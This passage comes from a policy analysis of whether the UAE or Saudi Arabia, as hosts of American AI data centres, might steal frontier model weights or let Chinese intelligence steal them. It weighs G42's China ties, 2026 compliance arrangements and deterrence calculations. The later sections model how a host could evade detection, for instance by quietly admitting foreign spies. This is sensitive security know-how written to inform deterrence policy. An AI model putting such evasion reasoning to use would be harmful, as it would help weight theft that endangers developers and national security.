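The best-documented US response to the UAE's ties with China was to withhold F-35 fighter jets. The first Trump administration promised the jets after the UAE recognised Israel in 2020, but the sale stalled under President Biden. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, cites American concern about Emirati purchases of Chinese communications technology, which Huawei supplied. The Middle East Institute says Washington reportedly feared that China might gain access to sensitive military technology. In October 2021, members of Congress drafted a bill that would have required an intelligence report on Chinese-Emirati cooperation within two months.

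American officials decided that the risk of a leak was too high without needing proof that the UAE had leaked anything, and the UAE bought French jets instead. An AI developer could keep its best models out of Abu Dhabi for the same reason. Hedging between the United States and China therefore harms a Gulf government even before any theft, and it can also leave fewer valuable model weights within its reach.

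### Chinese soldiers and a port

Two former senior American officials told Middle East Eye that the United States had concluded around 2020 that members of China's People's Liberation Army were at Zayed Military City, an Emirati base in Abu Dhabi (*US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*). They said the Emiratis had refused a request from American officials to enter part of the base. The two sources would not explain how the United States reached that conclusion or what the soldiers were doing, but both feared that the soldiers could spy on US forces in the country. The Emirati and Chinese embassies did not reply to the outlet's questions.

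In 2021 the Wall Street Journal said that a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi was meant for military use. A few weeks later the paper said that the Emiratis had stopped work at Washington's request. Classified American documents leaked in 2023 suggested that construction had resumed about a year after the halt. The UAE is open about some of its military contact with China, and in 2024 its air force exercised with China's in Xinjiang.

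The evidence about the base comes from two anonymous people, and the evidence about the port comes from leaked assessments that may have been wrong. If this evidence is right, the UAE gives way when Washington objects and later quietly does some of what it wanted. American officials knew about both projects and announced no penalty. Middle East Eye's *How the UAE keeps the US close while hedging against it* cites American and Arab officials who say the UAE faces few consequences for its sensitive Chinese projects. The Stimson Center says the motive is economic, because the United States may be able to keep the sea lanes open but cannot guarantee the Gulf's prosperity on its own.

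### What G42 gave up

G42 had commercial as well as technical ties to China. It built data centres with Huawei equipment. In 2023 it set up a $10 billion investment fund, 42X, with a Shanghai office, according to The Wire China. The fund bought a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

G42 changed course after the New York Times described American worries about the company in November 2023. Within weeks Peng Xiao announced that it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, telling the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides," as Fortune (2023) reported. In January 2024 a House committee still urged the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The company denied any connection with the Chinese government or its military industry, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024).

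Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment followed in April. The Biden administration had held it up until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

Accounts differ on how complete G42's break with China was. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) says that G42 began selling its Chinese holdings in 2024. But Bloomberg reported in July 2024, in an article cited by the Senate Banking Democrats, that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the China fund. The holdings may have left G42 but stayed in Abu Dhabi.

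Reports also differ on how much Chinese hardware G42 removed. G42 told American researchers that it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth up to $2 billion, but NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ*, a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, values the Huawei equipment that G42 said it had removed at about $150 million. The larger figure may include other Chinese equipment. Mail.ru's *Politico*, a summary of a Politico report, says that Commerce Department staff were still warning in 2025 that G42 used Huawei's products and services.

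According to the same Wall Street Journal investigation, the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to find out whether Sheikh Tahnoun could be trusted with advanced American technology. When American intelligence found signs that G42 was not distancing itself from China as promised, Gannon hinted at the problem to the Emiratis so that they could fix it, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*. His critics in Washington thought he had become too close to the Emirati leadership and had helped the US government overlook continuing ties to China.

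The episode gives a ruler considering theft reasons for both caution and confidence. American intelligence was watching G42's dealings with China closely enough to catch broken promises, which suggests a high probability of detection, d, for anything that involves Beijing. But Washington responded by raising the matter privately, and then gave Abu Dhabi access to chips. Abu Dhabi also got something valuable for giving up Huawei, so its Chinese ties had been useful partly as something to trade.

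### The compliance arrangements of 2026

By 2026 Washington and Abu Dhabi were trying to make G42's promises more formal. G42 says it lets Americans inspect its data centres and check its staff, and Sheikh Tahnoun has agreed to outside compliance checks. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, the company's facilities keep detailed records of what happens inside them. A sudden change in computing use could show that a customer was building a dangerously large model.

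In *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (Al Otaiba, 2026), the Emirati ambassador said that these controls, known as the Regulated Technology Environment, came with "active oversight by both governments". He also pointed to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on AI supply chains that the UAE has joined. Under that initiative, G42 announced an "Assurance Compute Framework" in February 2026 for keeping American chips secure. The Senate Banking Democrats object that this lets G42 help write the standards Washington will judge it by.

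The July 2026 export rule rests partly on this cooperation. The Commerce Department says in the Federal Register that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities against smuggling networks. When deciding whether to approve more Emirati companies, it will consider their compliance record. Senator Warren replied in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the UAE, unlike every other country in its new export group, belongs to none of the multilateral export-control regimes. She also called it a leading hub for illicit diversion of controlled technology to China and the Middle East.

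These measures would do little to stop the UAE from stealing weights itself, since G42 runs the monitoring system and its chairman is the official most likely to know of such a plan. According to staff warnings that Politico obtained, Commerce officials also thought G42 relied on unsecured systems that third parties could reach. If so, Chinese spies might be able to steal weights without the UAE's help. Senior officials, including Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, reportedly disregarded the warnings.

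### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi record is thinner and includes no known equivalent of the G42 missile allegation. The most striking episode dates from the 1980s, when the kingdom secretly bought ballistic missiles from China. American intelligence discovered them only in 1988. Washington protested, and the Saudis had the American ambassador replaced. When Iraq invaded Kuwait two years later, American troops arrived to defend the kingdom. The purchase did no lasting harm to the alliance because Washington needed Saudi Arabia against Iraq.

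Saudi Arabia's recent ties to China are mostly commercial and diplomatic. In 2023 Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh, and Beijing hosted the talks that restored Saudi relations with Iran. In 2024 a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. Washington seems less troubled by these ties than by the Emirati ones. In November 2025 Trump said he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia, and one of the former officials who spoke to Middle East Eye thought the Saudis "might be a little better" than the Emiratis on loyalty. But that is one anonymous opinion, and the F-35 decision also reflected Trump's wish for Saudi money and friendship.

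Riyadh has more reason than Abu Dhabi to keep a Chinese option open, because Humain waits for Washington to license each batch of chips and so has less to lose than G42 by buying from Huawei. But the Saudis were still hoping for the treatment that the UAE received in July 2026, which had required G42 to drop Huawei.

### "We are not hedging"

In a May 2026 speech in Washington, Al Otaiba said, "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging." His audience had influence over chip exports, so he had every reason to sound loyal. Emirati investment in AI computing does support his claim. Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM. Washington could easily seize assets on American soil, so a government preparing for a rupture would be unlikely to add to them.

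His claim is much less convincing for the country's foreign policy as a whole, given the reported port, the joint air exercise and extensive trade with China. Abu Dhabi seems to have sided with the United States in advanced computing while continuing to deal with China in other areas.

MGX's investment in the Paris data centre built around Mistral is a different kind of hedge. Mistral develops its own models and publishes the weights of many of them, so it offers a source of AI that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. This had obvious appeal after the June 2026 directive cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. The investment offers little protection against a chip embargo, because Nvidia is a partner in the project and its chips are American, but it doesn't alarm Washington as a deal with Huawei would. A government worried about losing access to American models can make this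 kind of investment openly, which weakens the case for stealing their weights.

EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) argues that Emirati leaders may have to decide whether keeping control of G42, their technology champion, matters more than its supply of chips. If G42 became a US company, it would find it much harder to return to Chinese suppliers. June Park, a political economist in Singapore, told EnterpriseAM that she expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its chip access without restructuring the company.

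### How good the Chinese alternative is

China could not easily replace the American chips. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. Huawei's main AI chip then had about a third of the computing power of the Nvidia chips that Washington approved for G42. Replacing the 100,000 chips a year that G42 once sought would have taken about 300,000 Huawei chips a year, more than Huawei was expected to make. Huawei's output has probably grown since, but Chinese AI companies also want more chips.

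An intelligence service running a stolen model would need far fewer chips, and could probably use Chinese ones after adapting its software.

American military protection is even harder to replace. China has one acknowledged overseas military base, in Djibouti, and its only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. It has also stayed close to Iran, which attacked the Gulf in 2026. The Financial Times, citing leaked Iranian military documents, reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese-built spy satellite in late 2024 and used it to target American bases during the war, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases*. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the report as a fabricated rumour, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Geo News' *China dismisses claims of aiding Iran with satellite intelligence on US bases*.

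American investigators also believe that a Chinese-made shoulder-fired missile probably brought down an American F-15E over Iran in April, according to an NBC report carried by The Jerusalem Post. That month, CNN reported American intelligence that China was planning to send Iran new air-defence systems, according to Harici, a Turkish news site. Missiles can change hands many times, and a satellite company may sell without orders from Beijing. Even allowing for that, China did not side with the Gulf states when Iran was firing at them.

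The next table applies this to the earlier estimates of the UAE's losses, on the generous assumptions that China could replace half of the lost chips but none of the protection, and that open models would catch up with the stolen one in a year.

| Penalty | Loss without Chinese help | Loss with Chinese help | Chance of punishment needed, without and with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cut-off | $6bn to $31bn | $3bn to $16bn | 2–13%, rising to 5–25% |
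| Full rupture | $68bn to $313bn | $53bn to $298bn | 0.2–1%, rising to 0.25–1.4% |

China's help would offset part of a moderate American penalty, which is the more likely kind, but would do little to make up for the severe one, the withdrawal of American protection. Ties to China are therefore most useful to a ruler who is sure the United States will never withdraw that protection.

### Beijing as a buyer

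American agencies learned from intercepted communications that China aimed to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Warren's letter. A policy analyst who visited the UAE on a trip sponsored by its embassy wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) that many American lawmakers and analysts had feared transfers to China, possibly including model weights.

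Stolen weights would probably be worth more in Beijing than in Abu Dhabi. Chinese developers trail the American leaders by some months and have the researchers to study a stolen model and build on it. But they can already imitate American models through distillation, and a shortage of chips limits what they could do with a better model, so Beijing may not be willing to pay a very high price.

Suppose the model is worth $1.7 billion to the host, as in the twelve-month case, and China would pay another $3 billion for it. The host's expected gain from trying to steal it rises from $0.74 billion to about $2.2 billion. If punishment would cost the host $20 billion and blame leads to punishment one time in five, the theft is deterred only if it raises the chance of blame by at least 56 percentage points, compared with 19 without the sale. But Washington would surely take a sale to China more seriously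 than theft for the host's own use. If it punished such a sale half the time, the required increase would fall to 22 points, and the sale would make theft hardly more attractive.

A Gulf ruler who sold stolen weights to China could be exposed through Chinese officials as well as his own people. American intelligence has intercepted communications about China's plans for G42 before. Beijing would also have proof of his guilt and could use it to demand further favours.

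### Letting Chinese spies in

A cautious ruler could let Chinese intelligence work in the data center and make sure that nobody investigated closely, instead of stealing or selling the weights himself. This still counts as host-state theft, but to Washington it would look much like an ordinary break-in by foreign spies, and he could claim to be a victim.

The host would risk little by looking away while China stole the weights. If American officials already suspected China, looking away might raise the host's chance of blame only from 15 to 20 per cent. With r at 0.2 and L at $20 billion, that would add $0.2 billion to its expected penalty, compared with $1 billion for its own theft in the earlier example. If the weights were worth $5 billion to China, and the host's help raised the chance of stealing them from 20 to 50 per cent, that help would be worth up to $1.5 billion to Beijing. Any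 payment between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion would leave both governments better off.

A government that has pledged $1.4 trillion in investment abroad has little need of money, so China would more likely offer Abu Dhabi something it cannot buy in exchange for stolen weights. After the missile attacks of 2026, the most tempting offer might be Chinese pressure on Iran not to attack the UAE. China could make such an offer because it is Iran's main oil customer, but it did not stop the attacks, and the UAE would have no way to enforce the bargain.

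The host government may also see nothing to gain from helping China steal the weights. It would not get them unless Beijing shared them, and the theft might persuade American developers to leave. A host that wants to be the region's centre for AI has its own reasons to keep Chinese spies out, and those reasons grow stronger with each developer that moves in.

Proof of complicity would be hard to get, so Washington might do better to hold the host responsible for guarding the site. Suppose it detected 60 per cent of thefts and responded to each by delaying chips for a year, at a cost to the host of $3 billion, whoever was to blame. Looking away would then raise the host's expected loss by 0.3 × 0.6 × $3 billion, or $0.54 billion, almost three times the penalty in the previous example. An honest host would also face an expected loss of $0.36 billion, because China would still succeed one time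 in five. Abu Dhabi would resent that, and it might accept the rule only in return for the guaranteed access to chips that it lacks now.
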